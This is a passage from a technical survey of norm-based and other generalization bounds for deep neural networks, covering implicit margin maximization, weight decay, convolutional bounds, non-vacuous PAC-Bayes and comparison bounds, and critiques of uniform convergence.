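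Trained weight matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but many of their singular values can be small. The bound therefore uses the sum Σ σ_i^p (whose p-th root is called the Schatten p quasi-norm), where the σ_i are now the singular values and p is between 0 and 2. The sum is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. For example, a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 1,014 of 0.01 has rank 1,024, but the sum at p = 1 is only about 20.

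The proof splits each matrix at a threshold τ. At most Σ σ_i^p/τ^p singular values exceed τ, so the part that contains them has low rank and the proof counts its parameters. The rest has a Frobenius norm of at most τ√h, so a norm bound covers it. The best τ gives, for one layer and inputs of norm at most B,

ln N(ε) ≲ 2h·(Σ σ_i^p)^(2/(p+2))·(B/ε)^(2p/(p+2)),

up to logarithms. N(ε) here requires an error of at most ε on every example.

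For the whole network, the required sample size grows with the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p+2). This exponent is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 2, compared with 2 in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues. We can choose p after training, separately for each layer. A small p weakens the effect of large spectral norms, while a larger p gives less weight to small singular values. A second version of the bound replaces the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms with the largest activations measured on the training data, which are usually much smaller.

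An earlier low-rank bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio contains a factor C^D, and Ledent and colleagues estimate that C is at least 11. The newer bound avoids this factor but is still vacuous for large networks. It also requires low-rank weight matrices, whereas most research has found low rank in the layers' outputs.

### Comparing the bounds

The table omits constants and logarithms and assumes that all layers have similar norms. The third column shows each bound's depth and width factors, apart from the quantity being controlled.

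| Bound | Quantity controlled | Depth and width | Rate in n | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | Number of weights | D·h | n^(-1/2) | The network has few weights |
| Golowich and colleagues | Product of Frobenius norms | √D | n^(-1/2) | The network is shallow and its matrices are close to rank 1 |
| Golowich and colleagues, depth-free | The same product and its ratio to the product of spectral norms | None | n^(-1/4) | Thousands of layers are nearly all close to rank 1 |
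| Path norm | Sum over paths of absolute weight products | √D, or none for two layers | n^(-1/2) | Each neuron has few large incoming weights |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Product of spectral norms, times T_j/S_j | D^(3/2) | n^(-1/2) | Spectral norms are small and few neurons have large weights |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Product of spectral norms, times the Frobenius-to-spectral ratio | D^(3/2)·√h | n^(-1/2) | Spectral norms are small and the matrices are close to rank 1 |
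| Lei and Xie | Path norm of the change from initialization, plus a term for the initial features | None, but two layers only | n^(-1/2) | The hidden weights barely move |
| Ledent and colleagues, p = 0 | Square root of the rank | D·√h | n^(-1/2) | The matrices have low rank, even if their spectral norms are large |

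## What training does to weight norms and margins

Each of these bounds requires some limit on the weights, but networks are often trained by minimizing cross-entropy with no hard limit. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights tend to keep growing. The bounds remain useful only if the margins grow at least as fast as the product of the norms.

### Why the weights grow

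Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always reduces the logistic loss. The loss therefore has no finite minimizer and approaches zero only as the norm of the weights goes to infinity.

For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the normalized margin is the smallest training margin divided by ‖w‖. The complexity term in the ramp-loss bound, 2MB/(γ√n), depends on the weights only through M/γ, the inverse of this ratio. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent brings the ratio to its largest possible value if some linear classifier fits all the training data. With a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after t steps are

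w(t) = ŵ ln t + r(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all data sets, the remainder r(t) stays bounded, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, although neither the norm nor the margin appears in the training objective. Such a preference among solutions that all fit the data is known as the implicit bias of the algorithm.

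The preference comes from the exponential tail of the loss. At large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(-m), so each step is roughly proportional to Σ e^(-m_i) y_i x_i. An example with a margin of 10 counts about 148 (e^5) times as much as one with a margin of 15. Late in training, almost every step is a positive combination of the examples with the smallest margins, as is ŵ. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

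### A two-point example

Suppose the input (1, 0) has label +1 and the input (0, -2) has label -1. The weight vector (a, b) gives them margins of a and 2b, so the total exponential loss is e^(-a) + e^(-2b). Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a grows at the rate e^(-a) and b at the rate 2e^(-2b). Starting from zero, this gives

a = ln(1 + t) and b = ½ ln(1 + 4t).

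The shortest vector with both margins at least 1 is (1, 1/2), so the largest possible normalized margin is 1/√1.25 = 0.894.

| Time t | Total loss | Norm | Normalized margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 3.0 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 8.1 | 0.857 |
| 1 million | 0.0000012 | 15.8 | 0.876 |
| 1 trillion | about 10^(-12) | 31.2 | 0.885 |

At first the weights move in the direction (1, 2), because the second input is longer. As that input's margin grows larger than the first's, it has less influence on the updates, and the direction turns toward (1, 1/2). Most of the improvement comes early. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/ln t, the general rate that Soudry and colleagues prove.

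In this example, longer training reduces M/γ from 2.24 toward a limit of 1.12. The complexity term for a ramp loss whose γ equals the smallest margin therefore approaches half its earlier value. If the bound uses the logistic loss instead, the complexity term grows with the norm even though the classifier is improving.

The test loss can also rise while the test error falls. If the maximum-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss grows at least like ln t, because the score on that example keeps growing in the wrong direction. Soudry and colleagues observed the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem does not cover such networks. The table shows the norm of the last layer.

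| Epoch | Norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the convergence result with margin bounds to explain why linear classifiers generalize. The explanation works only if the largest achievable margin is big enough. When a linear classifier can fit random labels, gradient descent still maximizes the margin, but the test error is 1/2.

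### The normalized margin of a deep network

Multiplying all the weights of a D-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its scores by c^D. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^D, where the vector θ contains all the weights. They also consider a version that divides by the product of the layers' norms:

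(smallest training margin) / (‖W_1‖_F × ... × ‖W_D‖_F).

Rescaling any single layer does not change this second version, γ/M. The complexity term in the bound of Golowich and colleagues is proportional to M/γ, so doubling γ/M halves that term.

Late in training, the two versions differ only by a constant factor. Gradient flow keeps the differences between the layers' squared norms constant, so the norms become nearly equal as they grow, and the second version becomes about D^(D/2) times the first.

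Lyu and Li show that, under gradient flow, a smoothed normalized margin never decreases after a certain point in training. For the exponential loss, let ℒ = Σ e^(-m_i) be the total training loss, where m_i is the margin of example i. The smoothed version replaces the smallest margin with ln(1/ℒ), which is lower by at most ln n for n training examples. Once ℒ is below 1, every example has a positive margin.

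1. The loss falls at the rate ‖v‖², so ln ln(1/ℒ) rises at the rate ‖v‖²/(ℒ ln(1/ℒ)).
2. D ln‖θ‖ changes at the rate D(θ·v)/‖θ‖².
3. Since the scores scale like c^D, Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions gives θ·v = D Σ m_i e^(-m_i). This is at least D·ℒ·ln(1/ℒ), because no margin is below ln(1/ℒ).
4. The rate in step 1 is therefore at least D‖v‖²/(θ·v). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at least the rate in step 2.

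The logarithm of the smoothed normalized margin is ln ln(1/ℒ) - D ln‖θ‖. It cannot fall, and it stays constant only while the weights grow without changing direction.

The norm ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/D), so the margins and the product of the layers' norms both grow like ln t at any depth. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs with a constant learning rate and reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell increased the margin to about 0.0012. The training loss was then below 10^(-800), far smaller than any positive number double precision can represent.

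### Stationary points and true maxima

A normalized margin that never decreases may still not reach its maximum. Maximizing it is equivalent to minimizing ‖θ‖² subject to every margin being at least 1. Lyu and Li prove that the direction of θ can only approach stationary points of this problem, known as Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. At such a point, θ is a non-negative combination of the gradients of the margins that equal exactly 1. This condition guarantees a maximum for a linear classifier, but for a ReLU network it is necessary and not sufficient.

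Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) give an example in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* where a network with two hidden neurons has to give a positive score to the inputs (1, 1/4) and (-1, 1/4). Suppose the first neuron starts out active on both inputs, with a positive output weight, and the second on neither. The second neuron then has no gradient and never changes. In the limit, after rescaling, the first neuron has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, which gives both inputs a margin of exactly 1. The product of the Frobenius norms is 4.

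Using one neuron for each input would reduce this product to 1.94, so gradient flow reaches only about half the possible normalized margin. The limit of gradient flow is not a local maximum of the margin, since arbitrarily small changes that bring in the second neuron would improve it. If the inputs were (1, 0.01) and (-1, 0.01), the product would be 100 at this limit and 2 with one neuron for each input. Gaussian initial weights would produce the bad start in the original example only about 0.6% of the time, but Vardi and colleagues also construct failures in which every neuron has nonzero weights.

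Their positive results require extra assumptions. Fully connected networks without ReLUs reach the global maximum at any depth. A two-layer fully connected ReLU network reaches a local maximum if, in the limit, no training example gives any hidden neuron an input of exactly zero.

All of these results describe infinitely long training and require the network to fit all the training data at some point. For ReLU networks, Lyu and Li also need infinitely small steps. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025) remove this step-size condition in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*. Their theorem covers constant step sizes and random batches of examples, but assumes that the normalized margin stays above some positive value late in training.

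The optimizer also affects which margin training favors. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study Adam, which scales each weight's step by its recent gradients. If the learning rate falls fast enough, Adam favors a large margin relative to the largest single weight, at least in smooth networks. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, it favors a large margin relative to a weighted Euclidean norm whose coefficients depend on the course of training. No fixed norm describes this preference, even in networks without ReLUs. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect Adam to maximize the margin relative to the Frobenius norms in the bounds.

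### Weight decay

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, which stops the weights from growing without limit. Let θ_λ minimize the sum. No weights with the same or a smaller norm can have a lower training loss, because their sum would then be below the minimum. So θ_λ also minimizes the training loss under the constraint ‖θ‖ ≤ ‖θ_λ‖.

For a ReLU network, the layers of θ_λ have equal norms, so this also limits the product of the norms in the Frobenius bound.

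But we cannot determine the norm limit from λ in advance, so we have to measure the norms after training and apply the doubling method. In the two-point example, λ = 0.01 leads to a norm of 4.1 and a normalized margin of 0.833, while λ = 0.000001 leads to 13.0 and 0.874. The margin approaches its maximum of 0.894 only as λ goes to zero. Lyu and Li cite a proof that homogeneous networks also reach the true maximum margin in this limit, but only if training finds the global minimum for each λ.

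Weight decay can also trap a deep network near zero. When the weights are small, the scores are of order ‖θ‖^D and the penalty is of order ‖θ‖². With three or more layers, setting every weight to zero is therefore a local minimum for any λ > 0. A hard limit on the norm does not push small weights toward zero.

AdamW, the usual way to combine Adam with weight decay, behaves more like a hard limit, but on the magnitude of the largest weight rather than the Frobenius norm. Gronich and Vardi cite a result that, for smooth models, AdamW's limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under such a limit. An h-by-h matrix with no weight above 0.01 in magnitude can still have a Frobenius norm of 0.01h, or about 10 at a width of 1,024.

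### Generalization rates for gradient descent

Other bounds apply to gradient descent only while the weights stay close to their initial values. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* takes this approach with the logistic loss. Near initialization, the scores of a very wide network are almost linear in the change in the weights. The theorem assumes that this linear model separates the training data with some margin γ, meaning that there is a unit-length direction in the space of all weights along which every y_i f(x_i) increases at a rate of at least γ. This property is called NTK (neural tangent kernel) separability.

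For D trained layers, a fixed output layer and inputs of norm 1, the expected logistic loss, averaged over the training steps, is then at most of order

D^6/(nγ²),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps times the step size must be proportional to n. An earlier result with the same dependence on n and γ required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth.

If the data are separable, some network at a distance of about 1/γ from initialization, up to logarithmic factors, has almost no training loss, and gradient descent stays close to that network. The class of networks within this distance of initialization has a complexity of order 1/(γ√n). For a smooth loss such as the logistic, the gap between test and training loss is roughly the complexity times the square root of the training loss, plus the complexity squared. When the training loss is close to zero, the squared term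 dominates, which gives a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The theorem requires a width of order n³·D^16·d/γ^8, again up to logarithms. For 60,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates, ten layers and γ = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10^41 neurons per layer. The bound is about 1,700, ignoring constants, and we would need 100 million examples to bring it down to 1.

The dependence on n can appear in much smaller networks. In the paper's experiment, two-layer networks of width 128 were trained on a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, where 1/γ is at most proportional to d. Their test error was about 0.15d²/n, in line with the predicted rate. The experiment does not test the factor D^6.

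### Stability of minimum-norm networks

Another approach measures how much a network's predictions depend on any one training example. A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one example changes the score on a new input by at most a small ε, with high probability. If the change never exceeds ε, the gap between test and training loss is at most about ε plus a term of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

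El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026) study the ReLU network with the smallest ‖θ‖ that outputs exactly the label, +1 or -1, on every training example. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, they prove that it is stable under three conditions:

1. A network of the same width, and no deeper, fits the data with a Frobenius norm of at most c in every layer, where c does not grow with n. This is a stronger assumption than separability alone.
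2. Some hidden layer k is close to rank 1.
3. The single number that this layer passes on is itself stable, changing by at most ε.

The layers above k multiply this number by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. Because the norms are limited and the output must be 1 or -1, the number cannot be close to zero on any training example. This keeps the constants from changing much when one example changes.

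Without the second condition, stability can fail. El Harzli and colleagues give a three-layer example with two training inputs, (1/2, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1/10) with label -1. Replacing the first input with (1/4, 0) changes the score at (1/2, 0) from 1 to 2, although the number from condition 3 stays the same. The predicted class does not change, so this instability causes no new errors.

The conditions are hard to guarantee. A known theorem implies the second, but only for very deep networks. If a three-layer network with c = 2 fits the data, about 209 layers are enough to ensure that one layer's Frobenius norm is within 1% of its spectral norm. The third is unproven, though El Harzli and colleagues report supporting experiments with eight-layer networks trained with weight decay. The analysis also assumes that training finds the exact minimum norm, whereas Lyu and Li guarantee only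 a stationary point.

Even when layer k has rank exactly 1, the final score can change by up to (1 + 8c^(2D-k+1))ε. This bound still grows exponentially with depth when c is above 1. For c = 2, ten layers and k = 9, the factor multiplying ε is about 33,000.

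## How large the bounds are for trained networks

A norm bound with a single norm limit is valid only if we choose that limit without using the training data, so we need a version that holds for a whole grid of limits at once to apply it to a trained network.

### From a norm limit to a trained network

For the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues, a one-dimensional grid is enough. Dividing the last matrix by γ turns a margin of γ into a margin of 1 and the product M of the norms into M/γ, so only this ratio matters. If we apply the doubling method described earlier to M/γ, then with probability at least 1 - δ, every two-class network and every γ > 0 satisfy

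R(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2AB(√(2 ln 2·D) + 1)/√n + √( ln(2i²/δ) / (2n) ),

where A = 2^i is the smallest of the limits 2, 4, 8, ... that is at least M/γ. Calculating the bound takes four steps:

1. Multiply the Frobenius norms of the trained matrices to get M.
2. Calculate the margin of every training example.
3. For several values of γ, count the share of margins below γ and round M/γ up to a power of 2.
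4. Add the three terms and keep the smallest sum.

The table is for a hypothetical three-layer network with M = 20 and B = 1, trained on 60,000 examples. The margins are invented, and the table leaves out the confidence term, which is about 0.007 for δ = 0.01.

| γ | Share of margins below γ | M/γ | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1% | 8 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 6% | 4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
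| 10 | 30% | 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The spectral bound depends on two norms per layer, S_j and T_j, so its grid has many dimensions. If the limits on each S_j doubled from one grid point to the next, rounding up in every layer could multiply the product of the limits by 2^D. Bartlett and colleagues therefore place the limits for each layer only 1/D apart. If every spectral norm is at least 1, rounding up then multiplies the product by at most (1 + 1/D)^D, which is less than e. The finer grid has many more points, but their number enters the bound only through a logarithm under a square root.

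### The norms of a network before training

He initialization, a standard way to choose the starting weights of a ReLU network, gives the weights of a layer with 512 inputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/512. A 512-by-512 matrix has 262,144 weights, so the expected sum of their squares is 1,024 and the Frobenius norm is close to 32. For ten such layers, the product of the norms is close to 32^10, or about 10^15.

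The layers roughly preserve the length of a typical input, although their Frobenius norms allow it to grow by a factor of 10^15. On average, each matrix doubles the squared length of its input, and the ReLU then halves it by setting about half of the units to zero.

An output row with weights of the same size has a norm of about 1.4. With this row included, and with B = 1, γ = 1 and 60,000 examples, the complexity term is about 6 × 10^13, even before rounding up M/γ. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2 × 10^34 examples. The spectral norms are only about 2.8 each, so their product over the ten square layers is about 33,000, but the spectral bound is still about 3 × 10^9. Covering all norms and margins at once adds very little by comparison. In the version of Bartlett and colleagues, it raises the confidence term from about 0.02 to 0.15.

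Training changes both the norms and the margins, but it would have to change their ratio enormously to make the complexity term small. For a term of 0.1, as in the earlier ten-layer example, nearly every margin would have to reach about 40% of the largest score the Frobenius norms allow.

### Bounds for convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same filter to many patches of an image. The layer's full matrix contains one copy of the filter for each patch, so with 225 patches, its Frobenius norm is √225 = 15 times that of the filter.

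Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, adapt the peeling argument so that only the filter norms appear. Each unit receives input from only k positions in the layer below. The squared length of the random sum over these positions is at most k times the largest squared length at any one of them, so peeling can continue with a single position and end with one pixel instead of the whole image.

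Galanti, Xu and colleagues extend the result to K classes in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*. Let M_c be the product of the filter norms and the norm of the last layer, k_j the number of positions in a patch at layer j, and b the largest root mean square length of any pixel. The complexity is then at most

(M_c·b/√n) × √(k_1 × ... × k_{D-1}) × (1 + √(2(D ln 2 + Σ ln k_j + ln K))).

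For example, a network might have four layers of 3-by-3 filters that move two positions at a time across a 32-by-32 image. Treating the layers as full matrices multiplies the product of the filter norms by 315. The new bound multiplies it by √(9^4) = 81 and uses the Euclidean norm of one pixel in place of the norm of the whole image. If all the pixels have similar norms, the image's norm is about 32 times that of a pixel, so the factor comparable to 315 is 81/32, or about 2.5. The new bound also has a larger logarithmic factor, and with that included it is about 70 times smaller than the full-matrix bound.

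The theorem also covers networks that use a different filter for every patch, since it uses only the largest filter norm in each layer. The improvement therefore comes from the sparse connections, not the shared weights.

In the 2023 preprint, Galanti and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network with 246,886 weights to separate two classes of CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. They fixed the filter norms, applied weight decay to the last layer and used squared loss, which does not make the weights grow without limit. With more than 10,000 training examples, M_c/√n fell below 1.

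This ratio is only the leading factor of the bound. To cover all norms at once, the theorem replaces M_c with M_c + 1. For four layers of 3-by-3 filters and pixels of length 1, the factors for patches and depth come to more than 500, so the full bound at 10,000 examples is at least 5, however small the filter norms are.

### Published values

Few papers calculate a norm bound in full, partly because many of the theorems contain unspecified constants. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does so for the convolutional bound of Galanti and colleagues, using networks trained with cross-entropy. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the bound on the error rate was about 3.1 million, and the test error rate was 0.5%. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the bound was 3.8 × 10^19, and the test error rate was 5.8%.

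Bazinet and colleagues attribute these values to the growth of the weights during training with cross-entropy. The patch factor also contributes. In a chain of 17 layers with 3-by-3 filters, about the depth of ResNet-18, this factor is 3^17, or about 129 million, regardless of the weights.

Nong and Ledent (2026) avoid this exponential factor in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. They count the few large weights in each matrix and control the many small ones through a norm. If most weights are exactly zero, the gap is at most of order √(D·s/n), where s is the number of nonzero weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is below 1 for ten layers and 60,000 examples only if the network has fewer than 6,000 nonzero weights.

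Nong and Ledent evaluated their bound on CIFAR-10 for networks with three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers of width 400 to 1,000, trained with a penalty that favors sparse weights. The bound was much smaller than one that counts all parameters, and it grew more slowly with width. But the comparison leaves out logarithmic factors, and Nong and Ledent say that their bounds "remain vacuous at realistic scale for large and deep architectures". *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion about norm-based bounds in general.

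*On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) reports an exception, with bounds below 1 for convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits into a small number of classes. Truong also states that the complexity of ReLU networks does not depend on their depth. The paper's lemma for linear layers still multiplies the bound by each layer's norm, so the claim can only mean that the ReLUs add no further factor.

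The lemma for removing a ReLU has no factor of 2, but it enlarges the class of functions h to include |h|. The inequality follows easily from σ(h) = (h + |h|)/2, but an absolute value is no simpler than the ReLU it replaces. In the earlier three-input example of Neyshabur and colleagues, including the absolute values raises the average from 1.5 to 1.75, compared with 1.625 for the ReLU itself. Applying the lemma to many layers therefore requires a separate limit on how fast the enlarged classes grow. The lemma alone does not establish independence from depth, so any numerical bound that relies on it without such a limit is doubtful.

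### Whether vacuous bounds can still rank networks

A bound far above 1 could still help compare networks if it tended to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. Experiments by Bartlett and colleagues gave this idea some support, since the normalized margins they measured mostly reflected the difficulty of the task. Weight decay had no visible effect on these margins.

In a larger study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Jiang and colleagues evaluated many norm-based bounds, including the Frobenius and spectral ones. Galanti and colleagues describe the bounds as extremely loose and negatively correlated with test error, so networks with larger bounds tended to perform better. They suggest that weight growth under cross-entropy could explain this.

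Dziugaite and colleagues published another large comparison in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025) note in *Position* that these comparisons often checked only whether a change in training moved the measure and the test error in the same direction. No single measure did well under every change.

Zhang and Louis tested what happens when a change in training barely affects the test error. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, and calculated the path norm each time:

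- With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew.
- With Adam and the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and did not move in a consistent direction.
- With Adam and a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude.

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. In a test with increasing shares of wrong labels, changing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reversed the trend of the path norm. The measure also kept changing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, in a direction that depended on the optimizer.

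Normalization layers can cause some of this instability. They rescale the output of the layer before them, so multiplying that layer's weights by 10 changes the norm of the weights but not the network's margins. Dividing by the margin therefore cannot correct for the change. Zhang and Louis prove that, in such networks, a run with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay can produce the same predictions at every step as a run with an exponentially growing learning rate and suitably adjusted weight decay. The two runs' weight norms can differ by orders of magnitude.

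A PAC-Bayes measure that Zhang and Louis describe as one of the most reliable was less sensitive to training settings, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. A bound based on the probability that random weights fit the training data ranked the three datasets correctly, but it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot explain why one training method works better than another.

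These findings do not contradict the theorems, since an upper bound can change by orders of magnitude while the test error stays the same. But they mean a falling norm measure is weak evidence that a network will generalize better.

### Guarantees below 1 from other methods

PAC-Bayes bounds can be small because they compare the trained weights with a prior instead of covering every network within a norm limit. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for MNIST. Dziugaite and Roy obtained an error bound of about 17% in 2017. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced this to about 2.3% in 2021, for a network with a test error of about 1.4%. These bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights, not to the ordinary network.

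A prior learned from data makes the bounds smaller, but it must not depend too closely on the examples used in the bound. One solution is to train it on separate examples. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) instead uses differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single example, and obtains non-vacuous bounds for deep networks on MNIST.

Compression bounds apply the first section's argument for finite classes to networks that can be stored in very few bits. Göring and colleagues cite 2022 bounds by Lotfi and colleagues, which are 11.6% on MNIST, about 58% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. These bounds hold only for the compressed network.

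Bazinet and colleagues extend such guarantees to the original network by comparing it with a simpler one. If the original network f makes a mistake, then either the simpler network h makes a mistake too or the two networks disagree. The error rate of f is therefore at most that of h plus the probability of disagreement, which we can estimate from unlabeled data. They tried three kinds of simpler network:

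- **Random subset:** They trained h on a random part of the training set and tested it on the rest. This gave the smallest bounds, but it is essentially an ordinary test-set estimate for h.
- **Compression:** They trained a network on half of the CIFAR-10 training data and then added a compressed adjustment of about 30 bytes. It improved the network only slightly, if at all.
- **PAC-Bayes:** They trained the prior on 60% or 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The final distribution of weights had a KL divergence of only 1.6 from this prior, so most of the learning had taken place before the part that the bound measures.

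Göring and colleagues use the network's representation, the vector that enters its last layer. They divide the training set into five parts and train five additional networks, each without one of the parts. Their bound for the original network adds three error rates, each with a confidence correction:

1. how often a nearest-neighbor classifier, applied to the representation of one of these networks, misclassifies the omitted examples;
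2. how often this classifier disagrees with the network that produced the representation;
3. how often that network disagrees with the original one on unlabeled data.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The final bound was 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. The method works poorly when the representation is poor or training is unstable. A small vision transformer had a test error of 37.1% on CIFAR-100 but a bound of 99.3%.

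The table compares the bounds for unmodified networks. The first four rows are from Bazinet and colleagues and use the same two networks. The last row is from Göring and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 networks had test errors of 0.6% and 4.7%.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter norms | 3 × 10^8 % | 4 × 10^21 % | None |
| Comparison, random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% | Unlabeled data and a second network |
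| Comparison, compression | 3.5% | 35.1% | Unlabeled data and a pretrained, compressed network |
| Comparison, PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% | Unlabeled data and a pretrained, noisy network |
| Representation quality | 2.6% | 13.0% | Unlabeled data and five more networks |

For larger models, the results depend on what the guarantee covers. Göring and colleagues obtained a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their bound applies to a nearest-neighbor classifier that uses the representation of DINOv2, a pretrained image model. For GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, Bazinet and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.152 on a loss that is always below 0.18, although the test loss was only 0.010.

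None of these methods gives a smaller bound than a labeled test set. If ResNet-18 misclassifies 5.8% of 10,000 test images, a binomial bound puts its true error rate at no more than about 6.4% with 99% confidence.

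## Whether uniform convergence can explain why deep networks generalize

Norm bounds are far above 1 for most trained networks. Better measures of the weights might fix this, but the problem could also lie in uniform convergence itself, which requires a bound to hold for a whole class of networks at once. The usual evidence against uniform convergence comes from two papers, whose results are narrower than later work often suggests.

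### What random labels show

In their random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the architecture, optimizer and training settings fixed and changed only the data. The table shows their results without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
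| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.2% | 0.1% | 59.8% |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. They also fitted images of random noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the random share grew. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge.

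Two-class networks that can fit almost every random labeling have a Rademacher complexity close to the maximum of 1, so the bound on the gap between training and test error is also close to 1. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap would be small even for random labels, so training error would be nearly as high as the unavoidable test error.

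Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results rule out Rademacher complexity as an explanation "unless we further restrict the network", and norm bounds are such a restriction. Suppose ten-layer networks whose Frobenius norms multiply to at most M can fit every labeling of n training inputs, each of norm at most B, with a margin of at least γ. Then for any random signs, the outputs of some network match the signs by at least γ on average, so the Rademacher complexity is at least γ. Golowich and colleagues bound the same complexity above by 4.72BM/√n. Hence M/γ must be at least √n/(4.72B), which is about 47 for B = 1 and 50,000 examples.

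A network may need a much smaller M/γ to fit true labels than to fit random ones. If M/γ were 5 for true labels, the complexity term for the ramp loss would be 0.21, even though the same architecture could fit random labels with larger weights. Consistent with this, Bartlett and colleagues measured smaller normalized margins for random labels. The actual values of M/γ are far too large for a useful bound, but the random-label experiments do not show this.

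Zhang and colleagues also question whether small norms explain good generalization. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which gives the minimum-norm solution for a fixed set of features. Preprocessing the images with wavelets cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. This comparison is only suggestive, because preprocessing also changes the size of the features, and norm bounds depend on that size too.

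### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound that is too large might still shrink at the right rate as the training set grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested this with five-layer ReLU networks of width 1,024 on MNIST. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 1 until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. This fixed the margin in the bounds, so only the norms and the training set size n could change.

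As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(-0.43). But the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. As a result, the spectral bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least like n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, these bounds would be at least about 6.6 times as large, while the test error would fall by a factor of 3.3. Even the VC bound, which depends on the network only through its number of weights and layers, shrinks like 1/√n.

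The result depends on the training settings:

| Setting | Growth of the bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batches of 1 | n^0.68 | n^(-0.43) |
| Five layers, batches of 32 | n^(-0.23) | n^(-0.44) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(-0.07) | n^(-0.35) |

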